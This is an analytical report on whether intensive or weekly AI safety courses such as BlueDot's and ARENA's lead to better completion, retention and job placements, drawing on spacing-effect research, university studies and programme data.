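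TARA did not test the bond separately. Participants also met in person in their own city and worked in pairs, so someone who stayed at home might have left a partner to work alone.

ARENA's participants had much more at stake. They had passed a coding test and an interview, then arranged to spend five weeks in London, where ARENA housed them. Leaving early would have meant giving up the accommodation and going home with part of the month still free, whereas a participant in an online course can simply stop attending.

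Most people who might have dropped out of ARENA probably never started. ARENA reported selecting 35 people, eight of whom could not attend for personal reasons. Counting all 35 lowers the completion rate from 96% to 74%. ARENA also reported making 30 offers, which would give a rate of 87%. The 35 selections and 30 offers are hard to reconcile, but excluding the eight who could not attend from the 35 leaves the 27 who started.

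These results therefore provide little evidence about whether BlueDot's online students are more likely to finish a five-day course than a five-week one. But they do make it hard to argue that a course has to be short for most people to finish it.

### A trial of two-day and weekly classes

The closest comparison comes from outside AI safety. Software Carpentry (2015), a volunteer organisation that teaches programming to researchers, trained its instructors in both two-day classes and online courses lasting several weeks, and reported that far more people dropped out of the longer courses. Only 67 of the 171 people who enrolled in the first six online rounds had finished, according to *So How Is Instructor Training Going?* (2013), a post on Third Bit, an organiser's blog.

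In autumn 2015 Software Carpentry tried a new course in two formats. Third Bit's *Three Flavors of Instructor Training* (2015) reports that 54 people started the weekly online version and 45 (83%) stayed to the end. Nine groups totalling 59 people took the same material in two days, joining the trainers by video, and all but a couple finished. The result fits the idea that people are less likely to drop out when a course is spread over less time.

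Even the weekly version had done much better than the earlier courses, which met every two weeks. That may also be because less time passed between meetings, although Software Carpentry had changed the course in other ways.

The trial was not randomised. People had to apply for the two-day version in groups but could apply for the weekly course alone. The organisers thought that some people in the two-day groups had been talked into joining to make up the numbers, which might have made them less committed, but it is also harder to leave a class when you came with friends or colleagues.

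Trainees then had to complete further tasks to qualify as instructors. Third Bit's *Looking for a Model* (2016) reports that 30 of the 48 people listed for the weekly class had qualified by May 2016, or 62.5%. That falls to 56% if all 54 people who started are counted. Its figures for the two-day groups add up to 46 out of 58, or 79%.

This advantage for the two-day groups is large, but results varied greatly by location. Everyone in the Paris group qualified, compared with four out of ten in Arlington. In-person classes held elsewhere in January 2016 were similarly uneven, with 16 of 20 people qualifying in Lausanne and six of 27 in Melbourne.

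Data Carpentry's *Instructor and trainee involvement* (2016) combined results from classes held at least 90 days earlier. About 56% of in-person trainees had qualified, compared with 51% of online trainees. The in-person figure includes groups besides the original two-day ones, and the online figure covers only two classes, with rates of 63% and 31%. Because rates vary so much within each format, the five-point difference is weak evidence that either format helps more trainees qualify.

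The trial is therefore better evidence that people will attend a short class to the end than that they will do the work required afterwards. An AI safety provider that wants its graduates to complete a project is likely to have the same difficulty getting them to do it.

### The comparison BlueDot could make

BlueDot probably already has most of the data needed to answer this question, because the video system it built for its courses records attendance. For each version of AGI Strategy, it could publish how many people it offered a place, how many attended each session and how many earned a certificate. In the March 2024 round, BlueDot introduced a system to remove anyone who missed two sessions in a row. The count should include people removed this way, because leaving them out would inflate the completion rate. BlueDot should also follow people for several months, so that someone who left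 an intensive course and finished a later one would count as having finished.

The weekly and intensive versions of a course might attract different people. In the weekly course in March 2024, professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions, undergraduates 5.9 and high-school students 4.5. Of the participants who found the course through a search engine, 7% dropped out, compared with 33% of the small number who came from LinkedIn advertisements. Many professionals cannot free a whole week for an intensive course. If more students chose that version, its completion rate might be lower even if the pace made no difference.

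BlueDot could avoid this problem by asking applicants which versions they could take and randomly assigning those who could take either. About 55 people in each version would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 80% and 97%. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% would take about 900 in each. Both sample sizes are somewhat too low, because people in the same discussion group affect one another's attendance. BlueDot trained thousands of people in 2024, so at least the smaller trial should be practical.

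Such a trial would leave out everyone who could take only one version. A teacher who is free for one week in August, for example, may have no option besides the five-day course.

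## Do people learn and remember as much?

People can attend every session of a course and remember little of it six months later. No AI safety provider appears to have published a test of its graduates months after they finished, so the best available evidence is research on memory and on university courses, and participants' and organisers' reports of their own learning.

### The spacing effect

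People remember something for longer if they study it on separate occasions than if they spend the same total time on it all at once. Psychologists call this the spacing effect and have studied it since the 1880s. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) combined the results of 317 experiments, in most of which people memorised lists or pairs of words. In 271 comparisons, people recalled an average of 47.3% of the material after spaced study and 36.7% after study without a break. Recall was better after spaced study in all but 12 of these comparisons.

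That gap of more than ten points doesn't apply directly to five-day courses, because Cepeda and colleagues counted study as massed only if the interruption lasted less than a second. Someone who reads about interpretability in the morning and discusses it in the evening has already spaced their study. For AI safety courses, it matters more whether a gap of a day is worse than a gap of a week, and that depends on when people need to remember the material. The table gives results from three experiments in which people studied the same material twice:

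| Gap between study sessions | Recalled 10 days later | Recalled 168 days later, first experiment | Recalled 168 days later, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 74% | 33% | 9% |
| 7 days | 69% | 47% | 14% |
| 14 days | 65% | – | – |
| 28 days | – | 56% | 26% |
| 84 days | – | 43% | 19% |
| 168 days | – | 45% | 17% |

A one-day gap was slightly better for a test ten days later and much worse for a test almost six months later. A week was also too short for the later test, and four weeks worked best. This fits a rule of thumb reported in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) that the best gap is about 10–20% of the time until people need the material. By that rule, participants who hope to use the material six months later would do best to review it after about three to five weeks. Neither a daily nor a weekly timetable leaves gaps that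 long, but a provider could add a review session a month after either.

Few experiments have tested memory over such long periods. When Cepeda and colleagues compared shorter gaps with longer ones, 80% of their data came from tests within a day of the last study session and only 4% from tests more than a month later.

Spacing also helps in real classrooms. Mawson and Kang combined 22 reports and found that students who spaced their practice scored about half a standard deviation higher, which would put the average one ahead of roughly 70% of a class that had practiced all at once. Gaps of seven days gave the most consistent benefits. The longest wait before a test was 42 days.

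Mawson and Kang stress that spacing means returning to the same material, so they excluded several studies in which students learned different words in each session and never saw any word twice. Weekly AI safety courses similarly change topics between sessions, covering interpretability one week and governance the next. Participants do get some repetition, because they read about a topic before discussing it and later units draw on earlier ones. But an intensive course has the same repetition at shorter intervals, so the weekly version benefits less from spacing than its timetable suggests.

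Longer gaps may also help less with reasoning than with facts. Cepeda and colleagues describe an earlier review in which longer gaps helped in more than 80% of studies of verbal information but in only a third of studies of intellectual skills such as mathematics. An introductory AI safety course teaches some facts and terms, but participants spend much of their time judging whether arguments are sound.

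### Short and long versions of the same university course

University students usually do at least as well in intensive courses as in semester-long ones. *Fast Track to Success?* (Matheny, Dell and colleagues, 2025) compared courses lasting six to eight weeks with courses lasting 14 to 16, using about three million enrolments at community colleges in Tennessee. It adjusted for differences between students by comparing each student's results across the two formats. The pass rate in the long courses was 77%. Students were about five percentage points more likely to pass a short course and about three points less likely to withdraw.

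Students' choice of course probably explains little of this difference, since many did not realise they had enrolled in a short course until it began. But teachers had changed their grading to suit the shorter term, so better grades do not necessarily mean that students learned more. In interviews, students and teachers also raised concerns about how much students would remember.

One comparison, at George Washington University, involved working adults who studied online, as most BlueDot participants do. The university cut its health sciences courses from 15 weeks to seven and put all new students on the short version, so they could not choose the format that suited them. Across seven pairs of courses with the same teachers, students' final papers and grades hardly differed between the two formats. However, average grades were between A-minus and A in both, which left little room for a difference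 to appear.

The closest match to BlueDot's formats is in *How Much Do Students Remember Over Time?* (Faught, Law and Zahradnik, 2016), which followed students in two health courses that Brock University in Canada taught both weekly and full-time. In the full-time version, one full day replaced two weeks of the weekly timetable, with the same teachers, content and assessment. For each student, the researchers chose 15 questions that the student had answered correctly in the final exam and asked them again three, six and twelve months later. A question counted as remembered only if the student had also answered it correctly in every earlier quiz.

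| | First-year course, 24 weeks | First-year course, 2 weeks | Fourth-year course, 12 weeks | Fourth-year course, 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 187 | 20 | 35 | 28 |
| Average final grade | 76.2% | 74.7% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| Remembered after 3 months | 61.6% | 59.3% | 59.6% | 55.5% |
| Remembered after 6 months | 47.5% | 44.0% | 41.9% | 37.6% |
| Remembered after 12 months | 39.1% | 35.0% | 32.6% | 29.1% |

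Faught and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the formats, but their conclusion that intensive teaching does not compromise retention is too strong. The intensive students were two to four points behind in all six comparisons, and with only 20 and 28 students in the intensive groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The main analysis also included the starting point, where everyone scored 100% by design, which shrinks the average difference between the groups. However, each quiz also included five exam questions that were not repeated, and after a year the intensive groups did slightly better on those.

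The difference between the two formats, whatever its exact size, was small compared with how much students in both forgot, which was around 40% of the repeated material within three months. A BlueDot graduate who starts applying for jobs three months after a course may have forgotten a similar share, whether the course took five days or five weeks.

Other follow-ups also found no lasting difference. In *The effect of scheduling format on long-term retention*, LaFountain tested graduate students six months after a statistics course and found that the timetable had no effect. Faught and colleagues describe a study in which students on a three-week course did better at the end than students on a 15-week version, but had no advantage three years later. By then, the researchers could test only nine people from the short course and six from the long one.

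Some researchers have instead looked at how students do in their next course, a more practical test of what they remember. *Compressed Course Study* (2020), a review from Montgomery College in Maryland, reports that Austin and Gustafson found higher grades in condensed courses but equal success in a later course in the same subject. In *Spillover Effects*, DeFeo, Watson and colleagues (2025) studied a university that replaced two semesters of introductory biology with one intensive semester. Their comparison included results in later biology courses, and they found that the intensive students performed about as well overall as those who had taken two semesters.

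### Why the two kinds of research can disagree

Research on spacing suggests that people will remember less after an intensive course, but studies of university courses mostly find equal or better results. The timing of exams explains part of the difference. Students in a three-week course have about three weeks to forget the first lecture before the final exam, compared with more than three months in a 15-week course. Austin and Gustafson (2006), in *Impact of Course Length on Student Learning*, suggest that this may be why students score better in condensed courses.

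Greving and Richter (2019), in *Distributed Learning in the Classroom*, showed that an early test can favour massed study. They had 191 seventh-graders read a text twice, either with no break or a week apart. The pupils who read it with no break did better on a test four minutes after the second reading. A survey or test on the last day of a course may favour massed study in the same way.

But early exams cannot explain why the follow-ups at Brock and elsewhere found so little difference. Semester-long courses may space out learning less than their length suggests, if teachers cover each topic once and students revise only before the exam. The follow-ups may also have been too small to detect a difference. BlueDot could check for one with little effort by sending the same short quiz to graduates of the five-day and five-week versions of AGI Strategy six months after each course.

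None of this shows that people can learn as much in fewer hours. Spacing experiments keep the total study time the same, and the teachers at Brock did too. So the results are relevant to AGI Strategy, which takes 25 hours at either pace, but not to the choice between a 15-hour fast-track and 40 hours of teaching.

### Seven weeks of reading in three days

In the most direct attempt to compress an AI safety course, a group at Harvard covered the first seven weeks of the AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum in three days, from 17 to 19 June 2022. Usually five people were present, though the number varied between three and six. They covered three weeks of the curriculum on Friday, three on Saturday and one on Sunday, when they also had time for further reading and short presentations.

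The group saved time by skimming. Participants read each text for a fifth of the time the curriculum allowed, then discussed it in groups of two to four for twice as long as they had read, plus one minute. For a 20-minute article, that meant four minutes of reading and nine of discussion. The organisers gave more time to discussion because they expected people to learn most from it, as they could clear up misunderstandings and pursue what interested them. After the last text for each week, participants discussed the whole topic for ten minutes and took a five-minute break.

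The weekend took about 16 hours, not counting lunch, compared with about 25 for the seven-week course, so it cut the hours as well as the number of weeks. Based on the reading times in the 2021 curriculum, participants would have read for only about 16 to 25 minutes for most of the original weeks.

The organisers planned to continue until 6 p.m. each day, but the group was exhausted by about 3 p.m. and stopped at 3:30. The organisers concluded that people could concentrate that hard for five or six hours. The intensive versions of AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety are just within that limit, but Frontier AI Governance exceeds it. But BlueDot's participants don't have to skim under time pressure, so they may be able to study for longer.

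All five people who stayed until the end considered the weekend a success and said they got what they wanted from it. One would have liked more time to read, but thought they would have enjoyed it much more if someone had told them at the start that they were only supposed to skim.

Everyone in the group already knew something about AI safety. The least experienced had just finished an introductory course on effective altruism, and others had contributed to safety research. The organisers thought people without this background could not have kept up, except perhaps those with strong technical skills. They also wanted at least one experienced person in the room, because small misunderstandings could quickly build up. They recommended the format to AI safety groups whose members already knew the basics, but had doubts about using it for newcomers, who might need more time to absorb the ideas.

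They worried most that participants would forget what they had learned, because cramming is a poor way to learn for the long term. They encouraged people to review and use the material, but knew that this was no guarantee. The weekend shows that a few motivated people with some background can get through the curriculum in three days and enjoy it. Nobody tested the participants, either that weekend or later, so we don't know how much they understood or remembered.

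### ARENA's skill ratings

ARENA has better data on what its participants think they learned. It asks them to rate their skills out of 10 before the first day and again on the last, where 1 means a complete beginner and 10 a complete expert. These are the average ratings from ARENA's autumn 2025 round, ARENA 6.0, and from ARENA's summer 2026 round, ARENA 8.0:

| Skill | Autumn 2025, before and after | Summer 2026, before and after |
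|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 6.8 → 8.0 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 5.1 → 7.1 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 5.8 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.2 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 |

Participants' confidence in specific tasks often rose more than their confidence in a whole field. In summer 2026, their average rating for building one kind of agent that learns from rewards rose from 3.3 to 7.9, while their rating for reinforcement learning as a whole rose by three points. The ratings for specific tasks are probably more reliable, because it is easier to judge whether you can build a particular program than how much you know about an entire field.

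Self-ratings are hard to interpret because people's standards change as they learn. Suppose an engineer arrives thinking that interpretability consists of a few techniques and rates their knowledge of it a 5. Five weeks later they know those techniques well but have discovered a dozen others, and again choose 5. The survey would show no progress. In autumn 2025, some participants told ARENA that they had not realised at the start how much they didn't know, so their ratings understated what they had learned.

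ARENA tried to check for this in summer 2026 by asking participants how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought the ratings were about right. Two thought they had overrated themselves, but a significant minority thought they had underrated themselves, which would make their progress look greater than it was. The check is useful, but it relies on people remembering how much they knew five weeks earlier, and ARENA did not use the answers to adjust the averages.

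ARENA also asked how long participants would have needed to reach the same level alone. Their average estimates, in weeks, were:

| One week of teaching on | Autumn 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| All four weeks | 10.8 | 9.6 |

Taken literally, the summer figures mean that people learn 2.4 times as fast at ARENA as they would alone. But participants were guessing about something they had not done, on the last day of a course they had greatly enjoyed. Some may have imagined studying full-time with the same discipline, while others may have allowed for weeks in which they would have done nothing. One participant seriously doubted that they would have learned even 10% of the material alone.

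The differences between the weeks are more informative than the total. Participants thought the evaluations week had saved them only a few days, so they were not simply praising everything. The estimate for interpretability fell by more than a week between the two rounds. ARENA did not explain why, but some of the summer participants had covered only about half of that week's material, so they may have been estimating the time needed to learn less material.

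Participants' comments about pace suggest that ARENA is close to the limit of what people can absorb in five weeks. They found some lectures rushed and asked for help in the middle of the hardest days, when they were struggling to keep up with the material from the morning lecture. ARENA is considering afternoon drop-in sessions and individual appointments with teaching assistants. Research on spacing also supports the requests for more time to review.

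ARENA already gives applicants a coding test. It could get much stronger evidence by also giving participants a few exercises on the course material at the start, at the end and six months later. Giving the same exercises to applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how much similar people learn without the course.

### Knowledge, skills and the optional project

BlueDot has asked participants about their learning and also assessed it, using its own judgement rather than a formal test. After the June 2024 alignment course, it concluded that participants had picked up knowledge "very well". Most interviewees could recall the gist of the main techniques, and their exercises, discussions and projects also showed that they understood these techniques.

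BlueDot rated its teaching of skills "okay, but not excellent". It had hoped to improve participants' critical thinking, writing and research taste, meaning the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. Most participants' research taste went from poor to okay, and few developed good taste. BlueDot gave motivation the same rating, because participants often failed to grasp how serious a catastrophe could be or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot considered most important. A twelve-week course was evidently too short to guarantee that participants understood its central argument.

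These results suggest that a shorter course would lose more in skills than in knowledge. People can learn the gist of a technique from a text and a discussion, and BlueDot's current technical course still includes both for most of the old topics. To develop research taste, they need to choose a question, find out that it was too large or too dull, and choose better next time. The project was the only part of the old course that gave them much practice at this, and several hiring managers had told BlueDot that newcomers lacked these skills.

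BlueDot also judged writing and research taste mainly from the projects. Now that the project is a separate course, BlueDot has little evidence of these skills in people who take only the taught course. Those who apply for a Project Sprint are probably more skilled and motivated than the rest, so their work will give too favourable a picture of BlueDot's graduates. The evidence was already incomplete before the project became separate, because half of the June 2024 participants never submitted one.

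The old project may also have helped people remember what they had studied. Someone who chose a project on interpretability, which the course taught in week 6, returned to the subject between weeks 9 and 12. That gap of three to six weeks is close to the best interval for remembering something six months later. Any benefit was limited to the project's topic, but nothing else in the course brought participants back to earlier material after so long. Graduates of Technical AI Safety can still get this benefit from a Project Sprint if they are accepted and it starts about a month after they finish the teaching.

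## Do graduates find work in AI safety because of the course?

Providers usually report placements, meaning graduates who move into a job or fellowship in AI safety. A placement is counterfactual only if it would not have happened without the course. If an engineer who has already decided to move into AI safety takes a course and starts a job three months later, the provider can count a placement, but the course may only have brought the job forward a little, or changed nothing. A biology student who had no interest in the field before the course and now works in it is much stronger evidence of the course's effect.

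In a 2024 passage quoted in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, BlueDot co-founder Jamie Bernardi wrote that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so the provider never learns which of their later steps the course caused.

### BlueDot's study of its 2022 course

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* is the most detailed attempt to separate the two. The organisers offered places to 342 of the course's 450 applicants. From the CVs, experience and career plans on the application forms, they judged that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 they checked the same people's LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and sent alumni a survey. They concluded that 123 people now worked roughly full-time on AI safety, 105 more than at the start. The 123 make up 36% of the 342, although BlueDot gives the figure as 37%.

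They then grouped the 105 people by the plans each had described in 2022. Like BlueDot's calculation, the table is based on the assumption that all 18 of the original group stayed in the field.

| Group | People | Share of the 342 | Effect BlueDot claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already worked on AI safety | 18 | 5% | – |
| Wanted to, but had not started | 85 | 25% | Found good roles sooner and did better in them |
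| Expressed no interest in an AI safety career | 20 | 6% | Entered the field |
| Not working full-time on AI safety in 2024 | 219 | 64% | – |

The study has two strengths. BlueDot counted everyone it had offered a place, including people who dropped out, and it searched online, so it could find people who ignored the survey.

The main weakness of BlueDot's analysis is that it did not look up the 108 people it had turned down. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months after the course began, and many people started thinking about AI safety for the first time. Some of the 20 might have been among them even without the course. BlueDot wrote at one point that "most" of the 20 would not otherwise be in the field, but in its conclusion it credited the course with all of them.

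The figure could also be too low, because some of the 85, though they wanted to work in AI safety, might not have found a job there without the course. BlueDot did not estimate how many, or how many months the course saved the others. Its staff were also judging their own course, and they did not publish the survey's response rate.

The organisers also could not check whether people who completed more of the course were more likely to enter the field, because in 2022 they had no reliable record of who attended or did the reading. This limits what the study can show about course length.

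Shortening the course might also affect the two groups differently. People who already want a job in AI safety may need only an overview and a few contacts, which a week could provide. Those with no such plans have to change their minds about their careers, and defenders of slow courses think that takes time. If a shorter course had served the 85 equally well but persuaded none of the 20, the share working in AI safety would have fallen only from 36% to 30%, which BlueDot could easily have mistaken for an ordinary difference between rounds.

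The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. That is roughly £7,500 for each of the 20 people BlueDot believed it had brought into the field.

### BlueDot's later figures

BlueDot has since published broader claims with far less explanation:

| Date | People trained | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 5,000 | Around 1,000 work in high-impact jobs |
| 2026 | over 7,000 | Hundreds work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute |
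| November 2026 | over 10,000 | 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course |
| 2026 | over 10,000 | "100s" now work on making AI go well |

BlueDot Impact made the first claim when it announced its new portfolio, the second in a profile on a jobs site, the third on its home page, and the last on its technical course page.

The 25% covers people who take up a role after a course, whereas the other claims cover people who hold certain jobs now, which could include anyone who already had the job when they enrolled. BlueDot defines neither "high-impact" nor "impactful". It also teaches biosecurity, so some of these people may not work on AI.

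The numbers are hard to reconcile. A quarter of 10,000 people is 2,500, which is more than the roughly 2,000 people BlueDot estimates work full-time on AI safety worldwide. Either "impactful roles" must be a much wider category, or BlueDot must count far fewer than 10,000 people as graduates. For 25% of graduates to be fewer than 1,000 people, there would have to be fewer than 4,000 graduates. That is possible if BlueDot counts only people who earned a certificate, or if the 25% covers only recent rounds.

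It is also odd that the total went from around 1,000 to "100s" while the number of people trained doubled. BlueDot Impact wrote in a 2025 job advertisement that it planned to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles that year. Meeting that target would have pushed the total towards 2,000. The newer phrase most likely covers a narrower set of jobs, but BlueDot has not explained the change.

None of these figures separates short courses from long ones. The home page gives one percentage for courses that people can finish "in a single intensive week or part-time over multiple weeks". The 2025 figure mostly reflects the longer courses, because BlueDot ran its first five-day course only in December 2024. Comparing the 36% from 2022 with the 25% from 2026 doesn't show that long courses place more people, because BlueDot measured the first after two years and the second after six months, and used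 different definitions.

### ARENA's results on the last day

ARENA reports its results for each round and is more careful about what it takes credit for. On the last day of each course, it asks participants whether they have a confirmed full-time position in AI safety starting within four months.

| Round | Participants | Confirmed positions | Held before the course? | Openings participants credited to ARENA |
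|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, autumn 2024 | 33 | 4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 8 | Mostly | Not reported |
| 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 4 | Not reported | One part-time role and at least two hiring processes |
| 7.0, January 2026 | 29 | None reported | – | One hiring process |
| 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 6 | All six | Two hiring processes |

Over the five rounds, 22 of 143 participants had a confirmed position by the last day. All six in summer 2026 and most of the eight in spring 2025 already had theirs when they arrived, which makes at least 11 of the 22. ARENA therefore led to at most 11 positions by the last day, or 8% of participants, and the true number is probably lower. One surprised reader of the autumn 2024 report asked how four people had got through full hiring processes in about a month.

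ARENA described the two people who began hiring processes during the summer 2026 course as "counterfactual placements". That was premature, because neither had a job offer yet.

A survey on the last day also misses most of what a bootcamp could achieve. In autumn 2024, 24 of the 33 participants were applying for jobs in AI safety or planned to, and some will have found one months later. ARENA does not appear to have published a systematic follow-up of its graduates.

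Individual success stories are weak evidence that the course leads to jobs. One doctoral student who took ARENA in spring 2025 gave a guest lecture on reinforcement learning during the same round. By September the student was a researcher at Google DeepMind and came back to lecture again. ARENA may well have helped, but a student who could teach part of the course was already a strong candidate.

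Placement counts, counterfactual or otherwise, also leave out a benefit that several participants came for. According to ARENA, these participants already had jobs and wanted the training so that they could do those jobs better.

The course can also help people decide against working in AI safety. After the autumn 2024 course, two participants were less sure that the field suited them. It is useful to learn this before leaving a career, but spending five weeks in London to do so is expensive.

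### What ARENA costs

The same reader cited a grant of £245,895 for the autumn 2024 round, or about £7,450 for each of its 33 participants. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) confirms the amount, but the grantmaker gave the money to ARENA without specifying a round. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) dates the award to July 2024, two months before the course began. The grant therefore probably paid mainly for that round, so £7,450 is a reasonable estimate of the funding per participant.

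The cost per participant has probably risen since. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists a further grant of £817,200. If it paid for the three rounds from spring 2025 to January 2026, it came to about £9,700 for each of 84 participants, though some of the money may have funded other work, such as the new teaching website.

Another commenter had asked ARENA how much the autumn round cost and whether it was good value. The organisers did not give a total, but replied that ARENA was among the most cost-effective technical training programmes in AI safety. They cited its selective admissions and the four participants with jobs and 24 seeking them, and noted that it pays for travel and accommodation but not stipends.

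The point about stipends is fair. Selective admissions are a weaker argument, because strong applicants are also the most likely to find work without ARENA. Each job would have cost about £61,000 if the bootcamp deserved full credit for all four, or the whole grant if it deserved credit for only one, although the second figure leaves out the value of the other 32 participants' later careers.

The commenter suggested that a hackathon would be a cheaper way to find out whether the work suited people. The organisers answered that hackathons are good for trying the work for the first time, whereas ARENA provides four weeks of thorough training and a project. This difference is a good reason to run both and to send people to the hackathon first.

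ARENA spends about as much on each participant as BlueDot spent in 2022 for each person BlueDot believed it had brought into the field. ARENA could match that only by bringing in nearly every participant, which is impossible because many already work in AI safety. To justify its cost, it has to make people better at the work or get them into it faster, and it hasn't measured either after the course ends.

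### Do courses help people win fellowships?

Many graduates try for a research fellowship before a job. BlueDot Impact designed its technical course to make people strong candidates for fellowships and lists eight programmes that its former students have joined. One is MATS, which pairs about 120 fellows with research mentors in each round. In *How to get into MATS*, MATS recommends bootcamps such as ARENA and ML4Good to people who need more technical skill.

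MATS has also checked whether earlier involvement in AI safety predicts success. In *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, it counted the kinds of AI safety activity listed in each of 2,203 applications for summer 2026, such as structured courses and research programmes. In random pairs of one applicant whom at least one group of mentors ranked for a place and one whom nobody ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher count about 52.5% of the time, with ties counting as half. That is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Among 791 applicants in the final stage for experimental research, the figure was 51.8%.

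This does not prove that courses are useless. The count gives the same weight to a week of reading as to months of research. People who take courses may also start out weaker than people who feel no need for them, which would hide any benefit. MATS could not compare particular courses because a fault in the form showed many applicants the wrong follow-up questions.

Knowledge of the field was a somewhat better predictor of whether mentors ranked an applicant. MATS asked applicants to rank risks from AI and scored their answers against its own ranking. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. An introductory course could plausibly raise someone's score, since it teaches the arguments behind such a ranking. However, MATS did not test whether the high scorers had learned those arguments on a course.

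Data on people who won fellowships are even less informative. The largest collection of alumni profiles covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Seven people had moved directly between MATS and ARENA. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many ARENA graduates applied to MATS and were rejected.

In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 former fellows credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with providing professional connections and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary and attracted mostly engaged and successful alumni. If introductory courses help in similar ways, a provider could shorten the teaching without losing the contacts, but a certificate for 15 hours would add less to a CV.

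### The number of jobs

A graduate who entered the field only because of a course may still add little to it. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good.

A research team with one vacancy might hire an ARENA graduate who would otherwise have stayed in banking. If the runner-up would have done the job 90% as well, the team gains the remaining 10%, and the runner-up looks for work elsewhere. If the team would otherwise have left the post empty, it gains a whole researcher. The course provider would report the same placement in both cases.

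For junior researchers, the first case seems more common. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. BlueDot thinks about the same number of people work full-time in the entire field. MATS received roughly 2,200 applications for about 120 places in summer 2026, and ARENA called the technical job market "highly competitive" in January 2026. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* argues that a career change can be worth less than it seems when many people want the same role, and that the success rate that justifies an individual's attempt can differ from the one that is best for the field.

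Żurek thinks the real shortages are of senior mentors, experienced managers, grantmakers and people who can build organisations. This weakens the case for shortening courses to attract more students, because extra beginners would mostly compete with one another. An intensive course for experienced people who will not commit to three months is easier to justify, but it may not reach them, since the Finnish weekend course appealed more to students than to professionals.

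Training more graduates is more useful if someone also creates jobs for them. BlueDot's grants for new projects and organisations may therefore help more graduates find work than any change to the course timetable would.

### Training people to build more powerful AI

A more serious objection to bootcamps is that they could supply engineers for the work their founders consider dangerous. ARENA teaches people to build and train language models, and the companies racing to make AI more capable want the same skills. These companies have more vacancies than safety organisations and can pay more.

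ARENA's organisers accept that their teaching is useful for both safety work and general AI development. One of their two main admission criteria, alongside technical ability, is therefore how likely an applicant is to choose safety. They also advertise mainly where people already know about AI safety, such as the job board of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

At the end of ARENA's summer 2026 round, 25 of the 26 participants had a job in AI safety, were in a hiring process for one, or planned to apply. The other planned to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity. This suggests that ARENA selects people who want to work in AI safety, but they may change their plans after a year of rejections and a good offer from an AI company. ARENA has not published how many of its graduates now work on making AI more capable.

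Figures from fellowships suggest that a small number of graduates go on to work on AI capabilities. In a survey by MATS, three alumni who had finished before winter 2023–24 chose "working/interning on AI capabilities" to describe their jobs. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, though one of them combined it with alignment. The third worked on startups intended to improve safety. By a quick estimate, about 30 of the 647 former fellows (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Fellows have usually gone further into the field than ARENA participants, so the share could be higher among ARENA's graduates.

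The counterfactual test applies to harm as well. If an engineer would have joined an AI company anyway, taking ARENA first does no extra damage unless it made them better at the job. The objection is therefore strongest against long practical courses for people who could not yet do this work, and weak against a five-day reading course, which teaches hardly anything a company would pay for.

### A study that would answer the question

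Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programmes, including BlueDot and ARENA, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results.

Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* shows why graduates should be compared with similar people who did not take the course. Future Academy, which is not among the 17, was a six-month programme for students and young professionals who wanted careers that do a lot of good. At the end, 92% of its fellows said they had changed their career plans in ways that would make them more useful. The organisers also surveyed the 30 best applicants they had rejected, offering a $20 gift card, and 71% of the 14 who answered said the same. The programme might have had some effect, but most of the 92% would probably have changed their plans without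 it. With only 14 people in one group and about 20 in the other, the difference between 92% and 71% could be due to chance.

Thomas-Walters proposes a larger version that does not depend on surveys. A provider would compare applicants it had scored just above the cut-off with those it had scored just below. The two groups should be about equally promising, so a later difference between them would probably come from the course. Eighteen months after the admission decision, researchers would check public profiles to see who works full-time on AI safety. Providers would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their data this way.

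The design relies on selection being imprecise near the cut-off, and MATS (2026) reports evidence that it is. It found that in three rounds, a standard coding test predicted who won a place, but not how highly mentors later rated the fellows.

The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. If 45% of ARENA's participants and 30% of similar rejected applicants ended up in AI safety, a simple comparison would need about 160 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. ARENA takes about six rounds to train that many, and a comparison limited to people near the cut-off would need more. BlueDot would need nearly 1,000 people in each group to detect the six-point effect it claimed for its 2022 course. It trains thousands of people, turns down more than half of the applicants to AGI Strategy and has raised $71 million, so it could run a comparison of that size.

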